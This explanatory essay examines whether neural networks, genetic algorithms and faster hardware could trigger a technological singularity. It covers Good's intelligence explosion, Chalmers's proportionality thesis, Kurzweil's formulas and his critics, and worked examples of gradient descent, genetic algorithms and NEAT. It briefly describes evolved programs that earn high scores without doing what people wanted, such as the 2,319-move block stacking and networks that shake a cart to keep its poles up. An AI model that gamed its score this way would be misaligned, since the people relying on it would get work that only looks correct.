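# Can neural networks, genetic algorithms and faster hardware bring about a technological singularity?

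## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven technical progress becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. The usual proposed cause is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. In one version of this idea, artificial neural networks, improved by genetic algorithms and run on ever faster computers, would come to outdo people at intellectual work. These machines would then improve themselves at a growing rate, leading to a singularity.

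The methods in the claim do not have to be used together. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, lists agents that learn from experience and systems that evolve by genetic algorithms as separate main paths towards a singularity, along with brain scanning and traditional reasoning software. The claim combines two of these paths, so success on one is not yet evidence for the combination.

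### Good's argument

The reasoning behind the explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. He sketched it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a report on an early kind of neural network, and gave it its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than any person could, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000 and that people would need to invent nothing afterwards, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it.

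He also expected the first such machine to contain a very large artificial neural net that would learn partly from reward and punishment, much as a child does. Each connection's strength would have a small chance of rising one step if the connection had just helped, and a small chance of falling one step if it had long been idle. Good used the word "mutation" for these steps, but the scheme is not a genetic algorithm because it has no population of rival nets and no selection among them. The 1965 paper is therefore a source for the claim's neural networks and intelligence explosion, but not for its genetic algorithms.

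### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has many meanings, nine of which Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, listed in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. People confuse three ideas in particular, each of which needs different evidence: a quantity that becomes infinite on a definite date, growth that is merely very fast, and a limit to what people can foresee.

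The infinite kind is a piece of mathematics, and it has a famous example outside computing. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday* (1960), fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains, the best fit made the growth rate proportional to about the square of the population:

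dN/dt = aN², which gives N = 1/(a(T − t)).

Here N is the population, t the date, a a constant, and T the date at which N becomes infinite. Under this equation, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A population of 1 unit a hundred years before T reaches 2 units with fifty years to go, 4 with twenty-five and 8 with twelve and a half. The fitted T was Friday 13 November 2026. Population was still ahead of the equation's curve at the halfway mark, but growth began to lag around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The day passed with a conference in Vienna, which the Hindustan Times covered in *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). The equation had described the past well, but its infinity meant only that it would have to stop being true by that date.

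Some arguments about computers use the same arithmetic. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), calls this a speed explosion and points out that it could happen without an intelligence explosion, or vice versa. Chalmers and Hutter both expect the laws of physics to stop either process short of infinity, and Sandberg found few writers, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. The objection that nothing real becomes infinite is therefore not enough to dismiss the whole idea.

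Machine intelligence could grow very fast and still be finite at every date. For example, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that if it doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty.

"Singularity" can also mean a limit to prediction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge chiefly meant this in *Technological Singularity* (1993), where he argued that our old models of the world no longer apply once minds greater than ours drive events. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), illustrated the strong form of this idea with chess. To know where the computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. A superior player who moved slowly would be just as hard to predict. Growth along a smooth curve, however, can be both fast and perfectly predictable,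 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's version of the singularity relies on this. Yudkowsky therefore complained that people who extend today's hardware trend to 2099, straight through the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradict the view that nobody can see past that arrival. The definition at the top combines very fast growth with a loss of prediction and control, but does not require anything to become infinite.

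### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. With this function, inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2 give a sum of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the unit outputs 0.4.

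The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture. Each later layer receives the output of the one before, and the last layer produces the answer. The fixed function is essential because without it, a hundred layers could compute nothing more than a single layer could. Once someone has chosen the layout, the weights determine everything the network does, so the practical problem is finding good weights.

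Gradient descent is the standard method, and one weight is enough to show it. Let the network multiply its input by a weight w. The input is 2, the correct answer is 10, and w starts at 3. The output is 6, which misses by 4, so the squared error is 16. Now raise w a touch, to 3.01. The output becomes 6.02 and the squared error 15.84. An increase of 0.01 in the weight has cut the error by about 0.16, so the slope of the error is −16. (Calculus gives the same figure directly, since the derivative of (2w − 10)² is 4(2w − 10).)

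The slope is negative, so w should go up. Moving it by a tenth of the slope's size gives 3 + 1.6 = 4.6, with an output of 9.2 and a squared error of 0.64. The slope is now −3.2, so the next step is smaller and takes w to 4.92, where the squared error is under 0.03. Further steps bring w closer to 5, the right value. The same procedure works for a large network with billions of weights, because a technique called backpropagation works back from the error through the layers and finds the slope for every weight in one sweep. The procedure needs an error that changes smoothly as the weights change, and it leaves the number and arrangement of the units fixed.

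### Genetic algorithms

John Holland of the University of Michigan invented genetic algorithms in the 1960s, taking biological evolution as the model. The problem of the single weight can serve again:

1. **Encode.** Write each candidate as a string. Four binary digits can stand for any whole-number weight from 0 to 15, so 0101 means 5.
2. **Score.** Apply a fitness function, the measure by which the search ranks its candidates. Here it is the squared error, and lower is better. Four random strings, 0100, 0111, 0001 and 1101, stand for weights of 4, 7, 1 and 13, with squared errors of 4, 16, 64 and 256.
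3. **Select.** Keep the better candidates, 0100 and 0111, as parents.
4. **Recombine.** Cut both parents after the third digit and swap the ends. The children are 0101 and 0110, or 5 and 6, with squared errors of 0 and 4.
5. **Mutate.** Flip each digit with some small probability. Most flips do harm (changing the first digit of 0101 turns 5 into 13), but only mutation can introduce a digit that no candidate has at that position.
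6. **Repeat.** Score the children and go round again.

The example above has only sixteen possible strings, so a program could try them all. But each extra digit doubles the number of possibilities. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 digits, and a search can examine only a tiny fraction of them. According to *Adaptive Computation*, an account of Holland's work, the first population is a random sample of such a space, and selection shifts each later population further towards the regions where fit candidates lie. Holland argued that this should work because recombination assembles "building blocks", small useful pieces that arose in different candidates. How far real evolving systems follow that principle is still disputed.

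None of the six steps uses a slope, so a genetic algorithm can search over things that have no slope, such as the number of layers in a network. The drawback is that the score rates the whole candidate, so it doesn't show which digit lowered it.

### Counting the computation

A search of this kind may have to build and test an enormous number of candidates, so the claim depends on how much arithmetic computers can do. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The total work in a job is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Each weight in a simple network requires about two FLOP per use, one to multiply and one to add, so a network with a billion weights needs about two billion FLOP to process one input. A computer that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs roughly 8.6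 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

The figures in this field are so large, and often so uncertain, that people compare them by orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders are a factor of a thousand. Hutter reports that estimates of the human brain's capacity cluster between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a range of one order. Opinions differed more at a workshop in August 1992. Vinge recalled that some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of the brain, while others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, which might make the gap ten orders. If speed doubles every two years, closing a gap of three orders takes about twenty years and closing a gap of ten takes about sixty-six.

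### The four premises

With the terms in place, the claim comes apart into four premises:

1. Neural networks can be generally intelligent.
2. Evolutionary search can find such networks.
3. Hardware will supply the computation.
4. The result will improve itself at an increasing rate.

The relevant evidence for the first premise is how networks perform across many different tasks, especially tasks their training did not cover. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour and sets consciousness aside, which at least makes the premise testable. A network counts however it got its weights, including by gradient descent. If networks stayed poor at some kind of task however large they grew, that would be evidence against the premise.

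The claim about evolutionary search depends on how a network was produced, so a network trained by gradient descent is no evidence for it. The best-known argument for the claim is an existence proof. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He grants that an opponent could attribute evolution's success to extraordinary luck or to a history too complicated to reproduce. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that some evolutionary process can produce human-level intelligence. Experiments would have to determine whether one can do so with a population that fits in a computer and a fitness function that somebody knows how to write.

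The hardware premise compares the FLOP that the search would use with the FLOP that anyone could afford. The first total depends on how wasteful the search is, so nobody can say how much hardware is enough without some estimate of the efficiency of evolutionary search. Powerful hardware could also arrive without producing intelligence. Vinge imagined that a singularity might fail to happen this way, with impressive machines that are not intelligent and hardware progress that levels off because people cannot automate the design work.

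Showing that self-improvement is speeding up requires a different kind of evidence, a record over several generations of how large each improvement was and how long it took. Chalmers defends this part of the argument by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to found computing, with an average person, and claims that a modest difference in ability made a huge difference in what they could design. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It also matters what is improving. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Their delays differ a good deal, since training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory. Evidence that software is improving ever faster would not show whether the other two are as well.

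### When capable machines do not run away

If the premises about networks, evolution and hardware are all true, and an evolved network on affordable computers can do whatever a good engineer can do, the world has gained the equivalent of one more engineer. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good answered that if a machine of ordinary ability were possible, one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. That factor matters because his argument for the explosion starts from a machine that already far surpasses everyone, not one that merely equals a person.

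Chalmers fills the gap with the idea of an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. He thinks artificial evolution probably is extendible, since programmers could improve the algorithm and run it for longer. That seems a reasonable expectation for the first step past human level, but an intelligence explosion requires the steps to continue.

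Here the argument rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain in one generation might yield only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. From a starting level of 100, intelligence would rise to 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and would never pass 122, even though every machine would be better than its designer. If each generation gained the full 10%, the level would pass 1,000 by the twenty-fifth.

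If each generation is 10% more capable than the last and takes a year, capability grows at a constant 10% a year, like money in a savings account. For the percentage rate to rise, the gains have to get larger from one generation to the next, or the generations have to get shorter. A cleverer designer might manage either, but if each new design has to wait for a new chip factory, the length of a generation also depends on how long the factory takes to build.

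## Who has made the claim, and on what grounds?

Different people supplied the four premises over about fifty years, and some had no interest in the other premises. No founding paper puts all four together. The fullest statement of the claim is in Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil's technical background was in software that recognises print and speech.

### Turing's child machine

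Alan Turing discussed both trainable networks and evolution in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. His "unorganised machines" consisted of simple neuron-like elements connected largely at random. A trainer would shape such a machine by interfering with it, as a teacher shapes a pupil. Turing thought that a machine with enough elements could learn to do whatever a general-purpose computer can do, and proposed simulating both the network and its training on a computer.

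Turing's report also has a few lines on "genetical or evolutionary" search, which Langdon quotes in a bibliography of genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs). Turing was describing living things, where survival tests each combination of genes. He gave no procedure for configuring his networks this way, so some later writers who credit him with a plan to do so are probably reading too much into the passage.

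Two years later Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, linked learning and evolution more closely. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. He did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

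Turing hoped his version of evolution would be faster than natural evolution, for two reasons. Survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can judge sooner. The experimenter can also do better than random mutation, because someone who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. A genetic algorithm has neither advantage. Turing's method therefore depends on a designer who already understands something about the design, and he offered no evidence that blind search would be enough.

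### Hebb, Holland and Good

Holland came to genetic algorithms from neural networks. He told Husbands in *An Interview with John Holland* that he programmed networks at IBM in the early 1950s, following the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. Around 1955 he came across R. A. Fisher's mathematics of natural selection in a library and saw that he could program that too. People typically asked him why anyone would solve problems by evolution when it is so slow. Some evidence supported their doubts, as R. M. Friedberg had tried to evolve computer programs, and a later paper from Friedberg's group showed that the process was slower than random search.

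Good also built on Hebb, whose theory of the brain he modified. He stated as a belief that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Good (1962) had already suggested that clever programming alone might not be enough. The machine might need random-looking networks with a structure something like the brain's, because training by reinforcement could work much better on them. Electronic pulses might repeat a million times faster than the brain's, but Good still thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a huge number of parts working at once. These are reasons to try a network, but he had no working example.

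### Programs that improve the way they improve

Good also had no algorithm for his explosion. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one in his 1987 diploma thesis, which he looks back on in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026). The thesis applied genetic programming to itself. At the lowest level, evolution produces programs that solve a problem. Each higher level evolves better methods for doing the evolution at the level below.

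The difficulty is the amount of computation required. To score one method fairly, you have to run it and see what it evolves. If an ordinary run tests a thousand programs, testing a thousand methods takes a million program tests, and going one level further up takes a billion. Schmidhuber estimates that computing was about a hundred million times more expensive in 1987 than it is today.

He calls these the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further ones. Having such an algorithm doesn't establish that its gains would accelerate. The thesis combined evolution with self-improvement, but its meta-evolution evolved programs rather than neural networks. His self-modifying networks came in 1992 and learned by gradient descent.

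### Hardware as the clock

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI programs improve at about the rate that their developers' computers get faster. If so, one can roughly predict when machines will match people by estimating the brain's computing power and extending the trend in hardware. Vinge reasoned similarly in 1993. He named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Three depended on better computer hardware: intelligent computers, large computer networks, and close links between people and machines. The fourth was biological improvement of the human brain. Because hardware had followed a steady curve for decades, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

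Predicting a date this way means assuming that the software will be ready when the hardware is, or soon after. It leaves open where the software will come from. Genetic algorithms are only one possible source, and Vinge's list did not depend on them.

### Kurzweil's three formulas

Kurzweil developed his version of the claim in stages. *A Formula for Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992), a magazine column, started with chess. A program can choose its move by calling itself from the opponent's side of the board to find the opponent's best reply, and so on down the tree of moves. In principle this plays perfect chess, but Kurzweil calculated that the opening move alone would take about 40 billion years. A practical program therefore has to stop early and judge the position by something simple, such as the value of the remaining pieces. That is enough for good chess but not for the board game Go,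 where he thought judging a position required recognizing patterns.

A month later, in *Another Formula for Intelligence* (1992), he proposed neural networks as the way to recognise them. The column discusses two approaches to machine intelligence, neither of which is evolution.

It had joined them by 1999. Chapter 4 of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* presents three "formulas": recursive search, neural networks and evolutionary algorithms. His example of the last is a million random sets of rules for buying and selling shares, which a computer evolves by testing them on past market data. After a hundred thousand generations, he wrote, the survivors should be very good investors. (His recipe has selection and mutation but no recombination, the step on which Holland's theory of building blocks relied.)

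Holland kept hearing the complaint that evolution is slow. Kurzweil agreed that it is, but argued that a computer can run thousands of generations in hours, days or weeks, and only has to do so once. He could also point to commercial results. General Electric had evolved jet-engine designs with more than a hundred variables, and General Motors had halved the number of expensive colour changes in its paint shops.

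Those successes were real engineering, but in each of them a computer could easily calculate how good a candidate was. Nobody had a comparable score for general intelligence. Kurzweil himself repeated a warning from John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, about a program that evolved a way to stack blocks. The solution met every requirement but took 2,319 moves, because nobody had asked for a short one. The investment funds were weaker evidence, since their superiority over human brokers was, as Kurzweil admitted, still controversial.

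In Kurzweil's account, the three formulas also need knowledge and computation, which he takes up in chapters 5 and 6. Programmers had tried to type in what experts know, one fact at a time, and found it very slow, partly because experts often can't explain how they decide. Kurzweil wanted to combine the formulas well enough for a machine to understand language, so that it could read and learn for itself. He mentioned a project in Kyoto, led by Hugo de Garis, to build a brain of a billion artificial neurons and have it read the Web. For the computation, he relied on exponential growth in computer power, which he expected to continue after the silicon chip. He had already made one successful forecast this way. He noticed that chess computers gained about 45 rating points a year, predicted that one would beat the world champion in 1998, and was off by one year.

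He also argued that when computers reach human intelligence, they will "necessarily roar past it". His reason was that people and networks both have to learn everything slowly, but once one network has learned something, engineers can copy its weights to millions of machines. This advantage is real, but it differs from the one in Good's argument. Copying gives every machine what the best one knows, but it does not by itself produce a better designer.

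Kurzweil acknowledged in the book that nobody knew the complete set of formulas behind intelligence, which left a large gap in his argument. He wrote that evolution had found an answer in a few billion years and that people would probably work out the full set in a few more decades. Until then, human engineers would still choose the layout of each network and the size, environment and survival rule of each evolving population. In *Information Technology Symposium*, Kurzweil (2000) described neural networks and genetic algorithms as methods he used in his own work. He was applying both to the stock market, which is far short of evolving a generally intelligent network.

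The Go program AlphaGo later tested part of the scheme. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by combining a search through possible moves with neural networks that judged positions. Kurzweil had been right about what Go required. But AlphaGo's networks learned by gradient descent, not by evolutionary algorithms, so its win was no evidence for them.

### From formulas to the brain

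By 2005 Kurzweil had a different answer to where the design would come from, which was to reverse engineer the human brain. This means working out how the brain operates in enough detail to build something that works the same way, and *The Singularity Is Near* has a whole chapter on it. He had already called the idea his primary thesis in 1999. In a talk for the website Edge, he argued that brain scanning was improving exponentially and that researchers already had detailed mathematical models of several dozen brain regions.

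The change matters for the claim about genetic algorithms because an engineer who can copy the brain's design doesn't need to evolve one. If reverse engineering had succeeded, it would have supported the premise that neural networks can be generally intelligent, but provided no evidence about whether evolutionary search can find such networks.

### Searle and consciousness

The philosopher John Searle reviewed the 1999 book in The New York Review of Books. For the sake of argument, he accepted all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power and what computers would do with it, but he objected that they had no bearing on whether a machine has a mind.

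Searle asked readers to imagine a man in a room who does not know chess. The man receives symbols that mean nothing to him, looks up in a rule book which symbols to send back, and wins games. He still doesn't understand chess, and Searle argued that a computer running a chess program doesn't understand it either. He said that a simulation of a brain need not be conscious, just as a simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza. He also didn't think neural networks would help, since an ordinary symbol-processing computer can carry out any computation that a network can.

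Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books that computing power was necessary but not sufficient. He argued that the whole system in Searle's Chinese room would understand Chinese even if the man inside did not, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons does. A well-made artificial stomach would digest pizza, he added, and he was proposing a machine that did the brain's work in the same sense. Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" could mean either that a machine behaves as though it were conscious or that it is conscious. His pocket calculator, he said, gets the right answers without any thoughts about arithmetic. Moravec (1999) took Kurzweil's side in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* and saw a clash between the intuitions of traditional philosophy and the newer sciences of mind.

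Searle denied only that computation alone can produce consciousness. He allowed that people might build a conscious machine out of something other than neurons if it reproduced the brain's causal powers. A machine with no understanding in his sense could still design a better machine. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so Searle's argument does not refute any of the four premises.

### McDermott, Allen and the complexity brake

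The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2006), in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, criticised Kurzweil's case, including the idea that an AI could reach a singularity by repeatedly improving itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007) considered those arguments in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* and found them unconvincing. He thought copying the brain was one plausible route among several and proposed another, in which programs quite unlike people would learn by acting in virtual worlds. In 2007 there was no long record of self-improving machines that could have settled McDermott and Goertzel's disagreement about whether self-improvement could lead to a singularity at all.

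Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves objected mainly to Kurzweil's date for the singularity, around 2045. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they accepted that it "might one day occur" but thought it was very far off. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the three ways they saw to get that software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.

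Their "complexity brake" applies to understanding the brain. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces, they argue that each closer look at the brain reveals more variation between neurons, so the task gets harder as knowledge grows. Kurzweil's prediction depends on this progress speeding up, but by their argument it would slow down. They were not much more hopeful about building intelligence from scratch, because AI programs of the time failed outside the narrow task they were made for.

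Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen did not appear to have read his book. He mainly answered the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. The genome's three billion letters hold about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million without the repetition, which is far too few to specify every circuit separately. So the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns. The genome's size does limit the length of the instructions for building a brain, but short instructions can be very hard to understand when the result depends on years of growth and experience, so the complexity brake could still hold.

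*One Half an Argument*, published on Edge, gives a more direct answer on software, using speech recognition as its example. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and the user had to train it for three hours. By the time of the essay, far better programs cost $50.

Neither side foresaw how little brain science the next advances would need. Engineers trained today's large language models by gradient descent on enormous amounts of text. These models do a far wider range of work than the brittle programs of 2011, so Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that such software required first understanding human cognition. Kurzweil's hope that machines would learn by reading has held up better than his later emphasis on the brain, but his evolutionary formula was not the main method used to build or train the models.

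### Holland's caution

Holland's doubts are the most relevant to that formula. In 2003 he said that machine sentience was possible but not near. When Husbands interviewed him in May 2006, he said he became very cautious when people claimed that they would use evolution and download human brains into computers within twenty years. He thought this was at least as far-fetched as some early claims in AI, and said there were "many rungs to that ladder", all of them shaky. That twenty-year period ended in May 2026, and nobody has yet downloaded a human brain into a computer.

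He objected to the schedule and to the missing steps. He did not think machine intelligence was impossible, and he named artificial neural networks as one possible way to reach it. But he thought Kurzweil's preferred method, reverse engineering biology, was a mistake, and he wanted models that worked at a more abstract level. Pattern recognition and drawing analogies seemed to him central, and researchers did not yet know how to produce either well.

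Husbands also asked whether anyone hoping to evolve machine intelligence would have to take development seriously, meaning the process by which a fertilised egg grows into an animal. Holland replied, "very much so". Genes guide cells that divide, change and influence one another as they grow, rather than listing the finished animal part by part. He suggested starting with a "seed machine" that could copy itself and from which more complex systems could develop, or at least with a theory of one. He warned that even this would not be easy or quick.

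## How can a genetic algorithm build a neural network?

A genetic algorithm works on strings, so an experimenter who wants to evolve a neural network must first decide what the string, or genome, will describe. The simplest choice is the weights. The experimenter fixes the units and connections, and the genome lists one number per weight. The genome can also describe the wiring diagram, which lets evolution add units and connections. For a very large network, it can hold a compact rule that a program uses to grow the network, a little like the biological development that Holland thought so important. Or it can hold the learning rule, the procedure that changes the weights when the network makes a mistake. All of these are forms of neuroevolution, and the textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives methods for each.

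### XOR, worked by hand

Exclusive or (XOR) is a standard small test. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This example uses threshold units. Each unit adds a fixed number, called a bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise.

A single threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b cannot compute XOR. It must output 1 when only one input is on, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above zero, and so must their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. It must output 0 when both inputs are off, so b cannot be above zero. Subtracting b from the sum therefore cannot make it smaller, so w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero. This is the total when both inputs are on, so the unit outputs 1 where it should output 0.

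The network needs hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output. Two of them feeding one output unit are enough. Each of the three units has two weights and a bias, so a genome is nine numbers, written here as hidden unit 1, hidden unit 2, output:

- Parent A: (1, 1, −0.5), (1, 1, −0.5), (1, −1, −0.5)
- Parent B: (1, 1, −1.5), (1, 1, −1.5), (1, −1, −0.5)

Both of A's hidden units output 1 when at least one input is 1. Both of B's hidden units output 1 only when both inputs are 1. The parents have identical output units, which output 1 only if hidden unit 1 outputs 1 and hidden unit 2 outputs 0. Each parent's two hidden units always give the same output, so the parent outputs 0 in all 4 cases and gets 2 of them right.

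Now make a child with A's first hidden unit and B's second: (1, 1, −0.5), (1, 1, −1.5), (1, −1, −0.5).

| Inputs | Hidden unit 1 (from A) | Hidden unit 2 (from B) | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The child gets all 4 right. Each parent had half of the solution, and recombination put the halves together, as Holland hoped it would. But the parents' fitness scores didn't show that either was promising. A network with every weight and bias set to zero also outputs 0 every time and scores 2 of 4, so a real search could easily have discarded A and B before they had a child.

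### Two good parents, one bad child

The order of the hidden units makes no difference to what a network computes. Swap the child's two hidden units, swap the output unit's two weights to match, and the result is a mirror image that also scores 4 of 4:

- Solution: (1, 1, −0.5), (1, 1, −1.5), (1, −1, −0.5)
- Mirror image: (1, 1, −1.5), (1, 1, −0.5), (−1, 1, −0.5)

Crossing these two perfect parents by taking the first unit from the solution and the rest from the mirror image produces the child (1, 1, −0.5), (1, 1, −0.5), (−1, 1, −0.5). Its hidden units are identical again, and it always outputs 0, so it scores 2 of 4. Taking the first unit from the mirror image and the rest from the solution is no better.

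Researchers call this the competing-conventions problem, and it gets worse quickly as networks grow. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, point out that a network with n hidden units has n! equivalent orderings. Three units can be ordered in 6 ways, and ten units in 3,628,800. If one parent lists its units as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A, a child can end up with C, B, C and lose A, a third of what both parents had. When evolution can also change the wiring, two parents may solve the same problem with quite different networks, which makes it even harder to tell which parts correspond.

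Some researchers gave up on crossover (another name for recombination) for this reason. In the early 1990s, Peter Angeline and colleagues evolved networks by mutation alone and thought crossover had limited prospects in this area. The textbook chapter *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems* describes an alternative, which is to keep a separate population for each unit in the network. Candidates for hidden unit 1 compete and breed only with one another, and each gets the score of the whole network it was part of.

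### NEAT

Stanley and Miikkulainen's NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolves a neural network's weights and wiring together. When it combines two parent networks, it matches up the genes that came from the same ancestral gene.

A NEAT genome is a list of connections. When a mutation creates a connection that is new to the population, the program gives it the next free serial number, and every descendant that inherits the connection keeps the number. Suppose the population begins with connections 1, 2 and 3, and a mutation puts a new unit in the middle of connection 2. The program switches connection 2 off and adds connection 4, which leads into the new unit with a weight of 1, and connection 5, which leads out of it with connection 2's old weight. The network therefore behaves much as it did before. To cross two parents, the program matches connections that have the same number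 and copies each one from a parent chosen at random. It copies unmatched connections only from the fitter parent.

The serial numbers reduce the competing-conventions problem but do not remove it. Two networks could inherit the same pair of hidden units from a common ancestor, and their weights could then drift until the units in one network had swapped roles relative to the other, as in the XOR mirror image. The serial numbers would still match, and crossing the two networks could still lose half of the solution.

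A new unit or connection usually makes a network worse at first, because its weights need a few generations of adjustment. In open competition the network would die out before then. NEAT therefore sorts the population into species and lets networks compete mainly within their own. It measures how far apart two networks are with this formula:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

D and E both count connections that only one of the two networks has. E counts those with serial numbers higher than any in the other network, and D counts the others. W is the average difference in weight between the connections they share, and N is the size of the larger genome, or 1 when both are small. In most of their experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen set c₁ and c₂ to 1, c₃ to 0.4 and the boundary between species at 3. Two small networks with four unshared connections would therefore belong to different species.

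The program then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species. For example, if one species has 50 networks with a fitness of 10 each and another has 5 networks with a fitness of 8 each, the total fitness after the division is 10 for the first species and 8 for the second. The program allocates offspring in proportion to these totals, so if the population stays at 55, the next generation has about 31 networks in the first species and 24 in the second. The division therefore allows a small species with a new design to grow quickly and prevents a large species from taking over merely because of its size.

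NEAT also starts every network with no hidden units, and added structure survives only if it proves useful. This keeps down the number of weights the search has to set at any one time.

NEAT solved XOR in all 100 runs with a population of 150. On average, it took 32 generations and evaluated 4,755 networks. The solutions had an average of 2.35 hidden units. One would have been enough, because NEAT can also connect the inputs directly to the output.

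A harder test was to keep two poles of different lengths upright on a moving cart without telling the network how fast anything was moving. NEAT needed 33,184 trials on average. The method that keeps a population for each unit needed 169,466, and an earlier method by Frédéric Gruau that grows networks needed 840,000. Gruau's team had written a special fitness function for this task because a network could otherwise score well by shaking the cart back and forth to keep the poles up. As with Koza's block-stacking program, this would have earned a high score without doing what people wanted. One of NEAT's solutions was small enough to understand. According to *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, another chapter of the textbook, its single hidden unit detected whether the poles were falling towards or away from each other, so the network didn't need to compute each pole's speed.

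Stanley and Miikkulainen also tested NEAT with parts removed and found that crossover helped, but growing networks from a small start helped far more. They used an easier version of the task, which the full method solved in 3,600 trials. Without crossover, it took 5,557. When they started from random networks instead of minimal ones, it took 23,033 and failed in 5% of runs. Removing species as well raised the failure rate to 25%. When they fixed the structure at ten hidden units, 80% of runs failed.

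More than two hundred later methods build on NEAT, but its successes were on networks with a handful of units. NEAT's genome lists every connection, which gets unwieldy when there are millions.

### Growing a network from a short rule

If every unit in one sheet of 100 by 100 units connects to every unit in another sheet of the same size, there are 100 million connections. A direct encoding lists each connection, so the genetic algorithm has to set 100 million numbers. An indirect encoding stores instructions for building the network instead.

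Gruau's 1993 method was an early example of indirect encoding. Its genome was a program of cell divisions that started from a single cell and could reuse the same instructions in many places. In 2002 Stanley and Miikkulainen still preferred direct encoding. They worried that an indirect encoding could bias the search unpredictably towards certain kinds of network, and Gruau's pole-balancing results gave them little reason to think it was more efficient.

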